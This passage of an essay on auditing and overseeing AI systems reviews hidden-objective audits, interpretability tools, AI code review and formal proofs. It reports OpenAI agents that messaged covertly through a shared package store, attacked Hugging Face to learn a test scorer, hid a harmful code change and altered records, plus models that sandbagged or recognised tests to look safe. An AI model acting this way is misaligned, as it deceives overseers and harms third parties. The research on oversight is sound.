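*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) reports the best-known test of human auditors. The researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what it had been trained to do, and three found the hidden objective. Those three teams could examine the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts.

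This is encouraging evidence that people can uncover a hidden objective in a language model. It does not show how much seeing the internals helped, because the teams that could see them could also search the training data. Four teams are also too few to estimate a success rate precisely, since three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true rate from about 20% to 99%.

Sheshadri and colleagues cite another experiment with human teams, by Taylor and others in 2025, in which teams that saw only prompts and answers could not identify the models that deliberately underperformed on tests. Human audits like these are hard to repeat because qualified people are scarce and can't take part again once they know the answer. So researchers have begun using AI agents as auditors.

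### Audits by AI agents

AuditBench contains 56 models, made by combining 14 hidden behaviours with two ways of training a model to show the behaviour and two ways of training it not to confess. The behaviours include flattering users, inventing citations and favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 carried out all the audits, so the results compare auditing tools and do not measure how well human readers perform.

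Each agent could chat with the model and, in most conditions, use one additional tool. The agent then submitted ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another language model judged whether any was right. The researchers ran 16 audits of each model with each tool, or 896 audits per tool.

| Additional tool | Audits that identified the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None, chat only | 35.5% |
| Many generated texts for the model to continue, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
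| Many generated prompts that make the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many generated openings for the model's own answer | 51.6% |
| Records of conversations from another automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Activations changed to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't use the model's internals. They use a separate language model to produce many varied inputs, which expose behaviour that ordinary conversation misses. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. When one of the tools made that model write user messages, the model invented users who worked there, which gave the agent something to investigate.

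Sparse autoencoders helped little overall, though they were useful in some cases. With one version of the model that is sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in one of 16 audits by chatting, eight with a sparse autoencoder, and 15 with either of two of the best tools.

Whether reading or changing a model's internals helped depended on how the researchers had trained the model. On models that learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confessing, five tools for doing this raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confessing, the same tools lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. An overseer who doesn't know how a fault arose therefore can't assume that a tool will help just because it helped on a test model.

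Tools can also lower success by distracting the auditor. Models steered towards honesty often produced false confessions, and the agents followed up those leads. Agents that received records from the other auditing program questioned the model only about a third as often as agents without them. Mukhtar and colleagues saw something similar in people who used error-highlighting software.

The success rates differ from the detection rates for spreadsheets because an agent could make nine wrong guesses without a penalty and every model had something to find. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure how often an agent would report a problem in a sound model. Current models are much stronger than Claude Haiku 4.5 and would probably do better. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that better agents may make fuller use of the same tools, which could also change the ranking.

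Auditors may be able to examine a model more directly by looking at its neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), comparing each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron before fine-tuning helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. The method needs a copy of the model from before the suspect training, which the developer will usually have but an outside auditor may not.

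### Testing explanations by changing the prompt

A good explanation of a model's behaviour should help someone predict what the model would do in different circumstances. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used this idea to test explanations of mistakes and other surprising behaviour that nobody had planted.

In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B explained a short piece of code that picks a random number. The code names its two inputs "max" and "min", but it multiplies by the first and adds the second. With inputs of 10 and 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but the model gave the highest as 9. The model misstated the range in 26 of 30 attempts because of the names. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, it did so in only one of 30.

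An AI investigator ran 5 to 15 such experiments on each behaviour, at a total cost of about $1 to $2. This produced thousands of explanations and measurements of whether each prompt edit changed the behaviour.

Karvonen and colleagues then asked whether reading activations would help an AI agent predict those measurements. The agent saw the conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. A change of at least 50 percentage points in the behaviour's frequency counted as changing it, and a change of at most 15 counted as not changing it. Some agents could also use a sparse autoencoder or one of two tools that describe activations in ordinary language.

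None of the three tools improved the predictions. The result held for two models under examination and for agents based on models from three developers. Letting Claude Fable 5 adjust the tools' settings and instructions overnight made no difference.

The descriptions usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour that followed, but almost never connected them. One tool's descriptions explicitly stated the cause for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. In the random-number example, an auditor might see descriptions about input names and about number ranges but still have to guess that one led to the other.

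Planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural faults because they look out of place. If a model's activations represent AI regulation during a conversation about cooking, an auditor can see that something is odd. The cause of a natural fault is often already in the prompt, like the names "max" and "min", so an auditor who sees it in the activations has no reason to suspect it. Tests with planted behaviours may therefore overstate how well the same tools find natural faults, much as easy seeded errors can overstate how well people inspect a spreadsheet.

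Karvonen and colleagues also re-examined four published cases in which a tool had pointed to a possible cause of a model's strange behaviour. In one, the model had ignored a calculator's wrong result because it had already worked out the answer itself. They judged that another language model could have guessed the cause in all four cases from a description of the behaviour. A tool that leads to a good hypothesis may therefore add less than it seems to, and measuring its contribution requires checking what an auditor would have suggested without it.

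The agents in this experiment could read activations but not change them or trace how the weights connected them, and the effects of some edits may be impossible to predict by any method. The experiment also covered only causes that a change to the prompt can reveal. For these, an auditor should usually run the edit, which takes little effort and gives a direct answer. Internals matter more for questions that no edit can settle cleanly, such as whether a model behaved well because it recognised a test without mentioning it. The results give little reason to trust the tool in those harder cases, where there is no measured answer to check it against.

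### The missing human detection rate

No experiment described here measures what share of the faults in a large model's internals a person can find. In one of the nearest human studies, *From Attribution to Action* (2026), people did two tasks in which they corrected an image model's errors by strengthening or weakening its components. Everyone succeeded at both, but one person corrected an error without identifying the problem or the component responsible. A successful repair is therefore weak evidence that the person understood the fault.

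In *Neural Transparency* (2025), 42 people designed chatbots using a display that predicted a chatbot's personality from the model's internals. They rated the display 5.98 out of 7 for helpfulness. As with the formats for reasoning traces, people may like a display without becoming more accurate, so accuracy has to be tested separately.

Researchers could measure how often people detect planted behaviours by mixing the models that Sheshadri and colleagues have released with versions that have no planted behaviour. Some auditors would have access to the internals and others only to the chat, and the researchers would count false accusations as well as correct finds. The auditors would need to be people who had not seen the published list of behaviours. About 100 independent audits in each group would be enough to estimate a detection rate near 50% to within about ten percentage points.

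A test that uses faults planted through narrow training would probably give a higher detection rate than auditors could achieve on natural faults, because narrow training tends to leave signs that are easy to read. Testing auditors on natural faults would require a model whose faults someone had already listed, and no such list exists for any large model.

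## Using machines to check more than people can read

In the summer of 2026, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI trying to understand why hundreds of the company's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents had left far more text than three people could read, so the researchers gave most of the reading to other AI agents, which they called "often-unreliable".

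### The METR and Redwood investigation

Two of the researchers worked for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may not be trustworthy. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI was running the agents on a cybersecurity test and intended each to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a shared place to leave messages. About 700 then joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

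OpenAI gave the investigators more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, along with about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Even if the average were only one million, the transcripts would contain about 975 million words. At 250 words a minute, reading them would take 65,000 hours, or nearly 11 years of full-time work for each of the three investigators.

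The investigators read many of the messages themselves, as well as passages from many transcripts. An AI agent picked most of the passages, OpenAI staff suggested some, and others were random. The investigators also spoke at length with nine OpenAI researchers.

Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, did most of the remaining work. They made twelve sweeps through all the transcripts, each looking for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people. For each stretch of text, the model listed the relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of others, and wrote a report. OpenAI provided the computing for free, and the investigators estimate that they used about $400,000 worth.

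The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was also too much to read. The investigators had little time for the results of three of the twelve sweeps and read a fourth set quickly.

### How the investigators checked the agents' work

| Question | What the agents did | How the investigators checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Were the transcripts nearly complete? | Searched them for the writers of 100 random messages | Counted matches: the exact action for 93 messages and the likely agent for six more |
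| When did each action happen? | Estimated times from clock readings in the transcripts | Compared 20 estimates with exact times from OpenAI |
| What did the agents do, and why? | Ran the twelve sweeps and wrote reports | Read selected messages and passages |

The first two questions have definite answers, so the investigators could measure how well the agents did. The 20 estimated times were right to within a few minutes. The investigators also set aside about 139,000 known times and had the software predict each one from its neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours.

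The search for message writers mattered most at an earlier stage. On their second visit, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts. An agent searched them for the writers of 15 messages about the attack and found three. OpenAI later searched the same transcripts more carefully and found six, so the agent had missed half of the matches OpenAI found. Even six matches out of 15 meant that most of the activity was missing from the transcripts. OpenAI then supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. METR concludes that the agents in the final set wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages. This conclusion is slightly stronger than the sample supports by itself, because one unmatched message in a sample of 100 is compatible with other agents having written about 5% of the messages.

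Questions about motives and deception were much harder to check. GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a harmful change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-looking description. The first analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive, and a second suggested that the first might have overstated the problem. Agents had also altered some of the records, and the sweep for alterations missed several cases the investigators knew about. One analysis agent also left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

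GPT-5.6 Sol was itself under investigation because it accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators saw no sign that it lied in its analysis, but they were not confident that they would have noticed. They thought that a person with enough time would have avoided most of the analysis agents' errors, but that they could not have completed the investigation in six days without those agents.

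A passage that an investigator has read is good evidence that something happened, but it is harder to establish that something did not happen. One sweep for agents trying to warn people about the attack found between three and six that considered doing so and none that did, but nobody knows how many such passages it missed. Reading 30 random transcripts by hand would not have settled the matter, because by the sampling calculation given earlier, they would have had only about an 11% chance of including any of five such cases. A better option might be to plant known passages in copies of the transcripts and count how many the sweep finds, as one would test a human inspector.

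The investigators also examined only part of the incident. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of the company's safeguards and the extent of the security breach (Greenblatt, 2026).

### Human review as AI writes more code

Software teams face a milder version of this problem. A programmer usually submits a change as a pull request, which a colleague reviews and then merges into the main code. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) cites a report from GitHub, a large code-hosting site, that AI agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month in June 2026.

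*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined human review of pull requests in public code projects from 224 organisations involved in AI. It compared early 2024, when its methods detected no AI-written pull requests, with October 2025 to June 2026. In the later period, people reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no detected AI use, the same share as in early 2024. The share was typically eight percentage points lower for pull requests with detected AI use, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor. Review fell most for 42 accounts that used automation to submit changes in bulk, from about half of their pull requests to less than 30%, or to about 40% counting only projects active throughout.

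Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines of code. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 36% of its early 2024 level for pull requests with detected AI use, and to 46% for the others. Over the same period, regular contributors submitted a median of 183% more code. If reviewers had written the same number of comments on that much more code, the rate would have fallen to about 35% of its early 2024 level. Reviewers may therefore be giving the same total attention to nearly three times as much code.

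*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compared private companies that adopted AI coding tools early with those that adopted them later or not at all. In the August version, which covers 718 companies, adopting AI agents led to 23% more pull requests but no statistically significant increase in completed tasks. Reviews took longer, and more changes needed revision.

The November version covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms. Woodruff (2026) reports in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* that the time from submitting a pull request to approving it rose by 56.1%, and comments per change rose by 38.6%. Firms moved people from writing code to reviewing it, and people who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews. Bug reports did not change significantly.

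These figures imply that reviewers at the firms wrote roughly 30% more comments per line, whereas Bodkin and colleagues found that comments per line fell by more than half. Companies can reassign staff to review, which may be harder for public projects. Woodruff also suspects that firms paying for software to analyse their engineers' work, as all of these did, are more disciplined than most. The studies also measure different things. Chen and Stratton estimate the effect of adopting AI, while Bodkin and colleagues compare two periods in which other things also changed. Some organisations seem to respond to AI-written code by reviewing more, and others by spreading the same effort over more code.

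In some organisations, reviews may take longer while more code is merged without review. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* cites data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, a vendor. Faros AI found that the median time in review was 441.5% higher in each organisation's period of highest AI use than in its period of lowest use, and the number of pull requests merged without any review was 31.3% higher.

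A fast review is also hard to interpret. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) reports that pull requests from OpenAI's Codex agent got through review about ten times faster, and questions whether anyone examined them closely. The evidence on inspection speed described earlier supports that concern, but small or simple changes also take less time to review.

Review can limit how much software people release. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* followed more than 100,000 developers and found that AI tools led them to save 180% more code changes but make only 30% more releases. The paper attributes the difference to work that still depends on people. This puts pressure on organisations to review faster. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (Hao He and colleagues, 2026) studied a company that told its engineers to double their output. It found that each reviewer's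 load roughly doubled and automated review overtook human review. The share of changes that engineers later reversed held steady, which is mildly reassuring, although engineers reverse a change only after someone notices a problem.

None of these studies measured what share of the errors reviewers found, because nobody knew how many errors the code contained. Some people at the companies that build the most capable models have largely stopped reading code. Bodkin and colleagues cite statements from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, and quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher who will "barely look at raw code anymore".

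### What AI reviewers catch

Many developers now have an AI system review changes as well. By July 2025, an AI reviewer covered more than 90% of pull requests at Microsoft, or over 600,000 a month, according to the company's *Enhancing Code Quality at Scale with AI-Powered Code Reviews* (2025). Woodruff reports that 79.1% of the firms in Chen and Stratton's study had adopted AI review tools, though people still did most of the reviewing.

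*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) reports an early experiment at OpenAI in which a model trained to criticise code caught more bugs than paid reviewers did, but also reported some that didn't exist. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone, and raised fewer false alarms than it did.

Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, tested much newer models on 90 changes to Django, a framework for building websites. AI agents had written all the changes, and each had passed a benchmark's usual tests. The researchers used stricter tests and a further check of the labels to class 55 changes as wrong and 35 as correct. Three Claude models, which could read the code and run their own tests, then reviewed every change at several effort settings.

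| Reviewer | Wrong changes stopped, low effort | Wrong changes stopped, high effort | Correct changes rejected, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 33% | 55% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 35% | 51% | 9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 22% | 49% | 11% |

(A few of the changes that Sonnet and Haiku "stopped" were reviews with no readable verdict.)

The best result is close to the average for people inspecting small spreadsheets, but the tasks differ too much to rank people and models. These errors had already got past one set of tests, so they were probably harder to find than average. The reviews were cheap, costing an average of 12 cents for Opus at high effort. If one change in six is wrong, 8.8% of the changes Opus accepts would be wrong, down from 16.7% without review. This is useful, but a team that relied only on Opus would still let through nearly half of the wrong changes.

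The reviewers may have done better than the table suggests. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the stricter test may have checked something the original request did not require, so accepting the change could have been reasonable. Without those 32, too few changes remain to show that higher effort helped. Claude Opus 5.5, itself one of the three reviewers, made these judgements about the stricter test, and the researchers recommend that a person repeat them. Two of the three researchers work for a company whose product uses an AI reviewer to approve code, though the results do little to promote that product.

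Asking the same model to review a change again seems to add little. Shen and colleagues had Opus review 20 changes a second time at high effort, and it gave the same verdict every time. Three independent reviewers who each caught 55% of the wrong changes would together catch 91%, but three runs of Opus might catch only slightly more than 55%. Because only 20 reviews were repeated, the true rate of changed verdicts could be as high as 16%, but even then the repeats would be far from independent.

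Opus had also memorized some of the official fixes during training. Given only the description of a problem, it reproduced 67% of the new lines in the fix. In reviews that seemed to draw on this memory, it accepted 71% of the wrong changes, compared with 46% in other reviews. The memorized fixes may have swayed Opus, as reference answers swayed the AI monitors described earlier. Those changes may also just have been harder to judge.

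### Whether AI reviewers and people miss the same problems

An AI reviewer is most useful when it notices things that other reviewers miss. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers in *Nature* and related journals. Some of the criticisms came from the journals' reviewers, and the rest came from agents based on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro.

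The scientists judged 82% to 86% of the AI reviewers' criticisms to be correct, compared with 92% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper and 79% for the worst-rated. When a second scientist judged the same criticisms, the two agreed about correctness only 86% of the time, so the smaller differences deserve some caution. The AI reviewers' correct criticisms were important more often than those of the best-rated human reviewers. The AI reviewers' mistakes often came from not knowing the methods of a narrow field, losing track of material across long documents, or exaggerating minor problems.

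About a quarter of the AI criticisms raised a point that none of the paper's human reviewers had made, and 82% of these were correct. But the AI reviewers repeated one another much more than people did. When one criticism was taken from each of two AI reviews, the two made the same point 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two human reviews. A typical AI review had about four points, so each point had nearly one match on average in another AI's review. Each point in a human review had only about 0.3 matches in another person's, even though human reviews were longer. AI reviews were limited to five points, which may explain part of the overlap, because reviewers who can mention only the main problems are more likely to choose the same ones.

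Together, the three AI reviewers made 46% of the points that people raised, and 59% of those the scientists considered correct, important and well supported. An editor who replaced all the human reviewers with these models would have lost about four in ten of the best human criticisms. Replacing one person would have changed much less, because a single AI reviewer repeated about 27% of a human reviewer's points, about the same share as another human reviewer did (26%).

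Nobody knows how many flaws the papers contained, so these percentages are not detection rates. Developers have since released stronger models, which may make fewer mistakes. Those mistakes may not be more varied, though, since the earlier evidence linked higher accuracy to more similar errors. For now, adding one AI reviewer to a group of people looks better than assembling a group of AI reviewers.

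### How Lean checks a proof

A person still has to decide whether to believe an AI reviewer's objections, and doesn't know what the reviewer missed. Mathematicians can avoid both problems by writing a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's kernel, the part that decides whether a proof is valid, has several thousand lines of code, few enough for specialists to study closely.

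In Lean, every object has a type, and a mathematical statement is a type whose objects are its proofs. For example, a proof that every multiple of four is even works like a function that takes a number and a proof that the number is a multiple of four, and returns a proof that the number is even. Given 12 and a proof that 12 is a multiple of four, it returns a proof that 12 is even.

The kernel checks that each piece has the right type. If someone supplies a proof that 12 is a multiple of three, its type doesn't match what the function needs, and the kernel rejects the step. A long proof consists of many steps like this, nested inside one another. The kernel applies the same short list of rules to every step and rejects the whole proof if any step has a mismatch. The result doesn't depend on whether a person or an AI found the proof, or whether they found it by careful reasoning or by luck.

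On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). A 76,000-line version followed on 25 November, and computer checks confirmed both versions (Rubinstein, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

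Nobody could have checked the first version by reading it. At 200 lines an hour, the upper end of the recommended pace for inspecting code, one person would need about 42 years of full-time work. Even if that person left only one wrong line in ten million, there would be an 82% chance of an error in the proof. The shorter version would take about 380 hours, or nearly ten weeks. The shorter version is much more useful to anyone who wants to understand why the hypothesis is true, but a person can know that either version is correct without understanding it.

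### What people still have to inspect

The kernel establishes that a proof proves a particular formal statement. A person has to check that the statement means what it should. Mathlib, the main library of mathematics written in Lean, expresses the Riemann hypothesis roughly like this:

for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ 1, and s is not −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is ½

A mathematician can compare this with a textbook in a few minutes. Lean's functions have to return something for every input, so Mathlib gives the zeta function, ζ, a value at 1, where it is normally undefined. That value has no bearing on the hypothesis, and the condition s ≠ 1 excludes it. This condition is harmless, but if someone added one that no number could meet, the statement would be trivially true, and the kernel would accept a proof of it.

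The statement also depends on the definitions of its terms. If a file defined ζ as a function that is never zero, the hypothesis would again be trivially true. A reader has to check the definition of each term and every definition it relies on. This is easier with Mathlib because many people have already used its definitions to prove familiar results. For example, it contains a proof that ζ(2) = π²/6, which would fail for most wrong definitions of ζ.

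Lean can list the axioms, or unproved assumptions, behind any theorem. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three standard ones. An author could "prove" the Riemann hypothesis in one line by assuming it as a fourth axiom, but the assumption would appear in the list. Lean's placeholder for unfinished parts of a proof also appears there.

Proof checkers have had bugs too, and a file could interfere with the software that displays the result. It is therefore safer to run the proof through more than one checker, written by different people, on a machine that the proof's author doesn't control. Knight and Leveson's experiment suggests that two programmers could still misunderstand the same rule, but this is less likely than with most software because the rules are few and precise.

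The part left for people to check is small enough for many of them to read several times, but it is also the kind of material in which they are most likely to miss a problem. A condition missing from a formal statement is an omission, like the speaker's fee missing from the workshop budget. A program could prove that the total in the budget equals the sum of every cost on the sheet. The program's author could not complete the proof until the total included the printing, but could complete it without knowing about the speaker's fee.

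A proof about software can be valid even if the statement it proves leaves out a requirement. Suppose someone proves that a sorting program always returns a list in the right order. A program that always returns an empty list would also satisfy that statement. The statement also has to say that the output contains the same items as the input, and someone has to notice if that condition is missing.

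Proofs have nonetheless worked well for software that people can specify precisely. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang et al., 2011) used randomly generated programs to test compilers, which translate code into machine instructions. The central part of one compiler, CompCert, had a machine-checked proof. The tests revealed errors in parts of CompCert that the proof did not cover, but they revealed none in its central part of the kind found there in every other compiler tested.

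Such proofs used to take too much expert work for most projects. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, reports that Yaron Minsky of the trading firm Jane Street spent 25 years telling people they weren't worth the effort. Minsky now argues that they are, because agents write code faster than people can verify it. Jane Street is building a team to make proofs routine, though one firm's plan isn't evidence that this will work. But if AI can write proofs as long as Alpöge's, the hard part of verifying a program may increasingly be deciding what to prove.

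### Why "this model is safe" has no formal statement yet

A language model is exact enough to reason about formally, because it is arithmetic on fixed weights. The difficulty is in the word "safe".

Researchers can state and prove some narrower properties of neural networks. For example, they can prove that small changes to a picture will not change how a network classifies it:

for every picture x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, f(x′) = f(x)

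Here x is the original picture, f(x) is the network's classification, and ε is the largest change allowed. Every symbol has an exact meaning, so a computer can check the proof. But if the original classification is wrong, the proof guarantees that slightly different pictures also get the wrong answer. Proofs like this also become much harder as networks grow.

A similar formal statement about safety would have to define harm for every conversation a model might have and every action it might take. Harm usually depends on facts outside the model. The same advice about a medicine may help one patient and injure another, and the same code may repair one system and damage another. The statement would therefore have to describe the patients, the systems and the model's users, and how the model's output affects them. Nobody has such a description, and there is no textbook definition of safety to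 compare one with.

People can write an exact statement that a model will never produce a particular sentence, but the model could still express the same idea in other words. A broader statement might be that a second model approves every output, but a proof would establish only that it had given its approval. If the second model is as unreliable as the AI reviewers described above, the proof would not improve its judgement.

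Proofs are more promising for the ordinary software around a model, such as code that keeps agents apart or limits the files they can open. Programmers can define precisely what this software must enforce, and a proof would hold whatever the model did. But the statement being proved has to cover every route agents could use to get around the restrictions. At OpenAI, the agents that attacked Hugging Face had left messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. A correct proof that no agent could connect directly to another agent's machine would not have ruled out those messages unless it also covered the package store.

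## Judging an oversight plan that depends on human inspection

Evidence about spreadsheets applies to AI oversight only through a chain of reasoning, and some links in that chain are much stronger than others.

### The argument from spreadsheets to AI

1. People who inspect small spreadsheets miss about 40% of the errors on average, even though they can see every formula.
2. They miss them mainly because of how human attention and judgement work, and would miss errors in other material too.
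3. Inspecting a model's reasoning traces or internals draws on the same abilities and is at least as hard.
4. People who inspect traces or internals will therefore miss a large share of the faults.
5. Some oversight plans are adequate only if people find nearly every serious fault.
6. Those plans are therefore inadequate unless something else catches what people miss.

The average of 40% of errors missed is well supported, although individual experiments ranged from 28% to 63%. There is also good evidence that human limits cause the misses, because people miss errors at broadly similar rates in program code and ordinary prose. But those limits don't fix the rate. The professionals in Porter and Votta's study found nearly twice as many errors when each had an assigned procedure, so the same people could do much better or worse than average.

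The weakest step is the claim that AI material is at least as hard to inspect as a spreadsheet. A spreadsheet inspector looks for a mistake that resembles correct work, whereas someone overseeing an AI system may be looking for an intention, and models have often written their intentions down. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage" as examples. Such sentences are easier to notice than a formula range that stops one row short. Nobody has measured how often people detect problems in a model's internals, so for internals "at least as hard" is a guess, though a reasonable one.

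People will therefore probably miss many faults that look like ordinary reasoning, but the argument is little help in predicting how often they will miss faults that a model's output states openly. The 60% detection rate doesn't apply to either kind of fault.

Whether a plan fails also depends on its purpose, since a detection rate high enough to measure a common fault can be far too low to stop a single act of sabotage.

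### Reasons to expect worse results than with spreadsheets

AI systems are far larger than any spreadsheet, and nobody has written down what most of a network's inner steps should be. A treasurer who doubts a total can add up the column again, but an auditor who finds something surprising in a network may be unable to decide whether it is wrong.

The most important difference from auditing a budget is that training can make a model's output look acceptable without making it right. Korbak and colleagues warn that when developers reward answers that look good, the trace may also be pushed to look good, because the same weights often produce both. Developers have also rewarded or penalised traces by accident. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, this happened at OpenAI and at Anthropic, where traces were exposed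 to grading in 8% of training episodes for three models. OpenAI concluded that its accidents probably had no substantial effect on how well people could monitor the models.

### Reasons to expect better results

An auditor can rerun a model and change its activations, which often reveals more than reading does. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by a Google DeepMind team in December 2025, describes an example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misbehaviour in the company's usual tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, because the model had become better at recognising when it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a pattern associated with recognising tests from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They had found the pattern by comparing activations on a single pair of prompts, and they understood little else about the model's internals.

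Someone asking whether a model ever deceives its users needs to find only one clear case, whereas the treasurer has to find every error before relying on the total. One case would not show how common the deception is or whether the model has other faults.

Every copy of a model has the same weights, so a fault may appear in thousands of conversations, giving inspectors many chances to notice it. If a reader has an independent 30% chance of noticing the fault in each conversation where it appears, the chance of noticing it at least once in ten such conversations is 97%. But if the reader misses it for the same reason every time, reading ten conversations helps little more than reading one.

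Machines can read the whole computation, though different machines miss some of the same faults. This advantage, like the others, helps most with faults that recur or leave a clear sign. The reasons for pessimism apply most strongly to rare faults that a model's training has made hard to see.

### Amodei's case for a diagnostic test

The best-known case for interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside, is *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A deceptive model might behave well whenever people tested it, so good behaviour can't rule out deception. Amodei compares testing behaviour to asking people whether they are terrorists, which may tell you something but is unreliable.

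Amodei therefore wants a "brain scan" for models that would be very likely to find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses that let users get around safeguards. Developers would scan a model, correct it through training and scan it again, much as a doctor uses an MRI scan before and after treatment. Amodei did not think such a scan existed yet, but strongly expected one within 5 to 10 years. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

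This proposal requires a known detection rate and false alarm rate, but not an understanding of the whole network. Doctors diagnose many diseases without a complete theory of the body, but they know these rates for many of their tests, while nobody knows them for a scan of a large model. Researchers had found more than 30 million features in one mid-sized model, but Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts. By that estimate, they had found at most about 3% of the model's concepts.

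Progress since then has been mixed. Single neurons have proved more readable than Amodei's essay suggests, but in AuditBench, tools for reading model internals helped less than the best tools for generating varied prompts. Lindsey's 2026 account of the Anthropic team's priorities puts less emphasis on breaking networks down completely.

The medical comparison leaves out the risk that training will change a model in response to what the scan measures, which doesn't happen with a tumour. If developers kept retraining a model until the scan showed no problems, they could select for problems that the scan can't detect. They would need at least one test that they don't use to guide retraining, and a clean result on that test would be more informative than a clean scan.

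### Nanda's case for several imperfect layers

Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, used to think that interpretability could lead to highly reliable safeguards, but he argued against this in 2025. He agreed that a model's behaviour can mislead, but pointed out that its internals can too. Interpretability tools miss features and leave part of the computation unexplained, and researchers have no ground truth to check their explanations against. A model may also contain many odd rules for special cases. A capable enough system might learn to arrange its computations so that a particular tool can't read them.

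Nanda's strongest point is that an auditor who finds no mechanism for deception can't tell whether the model is honest or the mechanism was missed, although finding one would establish something definite. It is also unclear whether an auditor would need to understand 90% of a network or 99.99% to be confident. Nanda suggested that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. Nanda doubted that any current method would achieve this for systems much more intelligent than people, but was less sure what large numbers of AI researchers might discover.

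AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues that reducing a model to its main features loses the rare cases, which both performance and safety depend on. This argument counts against an oversight plan that would run only the parts of a model that people understand.

Nanda still considered interpretability worth pursuing as one layer among several. Even a weak method is useful if it catches some faults that the others miss. Three independent layers that each caught 90% of faults would together catch 99.9%. But if 5% of faults were invisible to all three, together they could catch at most 95%. The value of layers therefore depends on how much their misses overlap, which is hard to measure for faults nobody has found.

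Nanda's later statements are consistent with this. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda called for "a portfolio of different things" and praised probes, simple classifiers trained to recognise one kind of pattern in a model's activations. Probes take little compute, so a developer can run them on everything and save slower checks for what the probes flag. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the Google DeepMind team was disappointed by attempts to reverse-engineer whole networks. It recommends trying simple methods first and judging methods by objective tasks, such as finding a hidden goal that someone else has planted.

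### Korbak and colleagues' case for monitoring traces

Korbak and colleagues, about 40 researchers from several companies and institutes, called trace monitoring a new and fragile opportunity. They had in mind software that reads traces and flags suspicious ones, perhaps for closer review. In such a plan, human detection rates matter mainly when people review the flagged traces.

The case for monitoring a model's written reasoning begins with how a transformer works. As it processes a token, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. A result from a late layer can reach an early one only if the model writes a token and then reads it. A long enough series of dependent steps must therefore pass through the text, which acts as the model's working memory. Models learned to write from human language, so by default people can understand this text. On easier tasks, a model may write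 out its reasoning without needing to, but this is less dependable.

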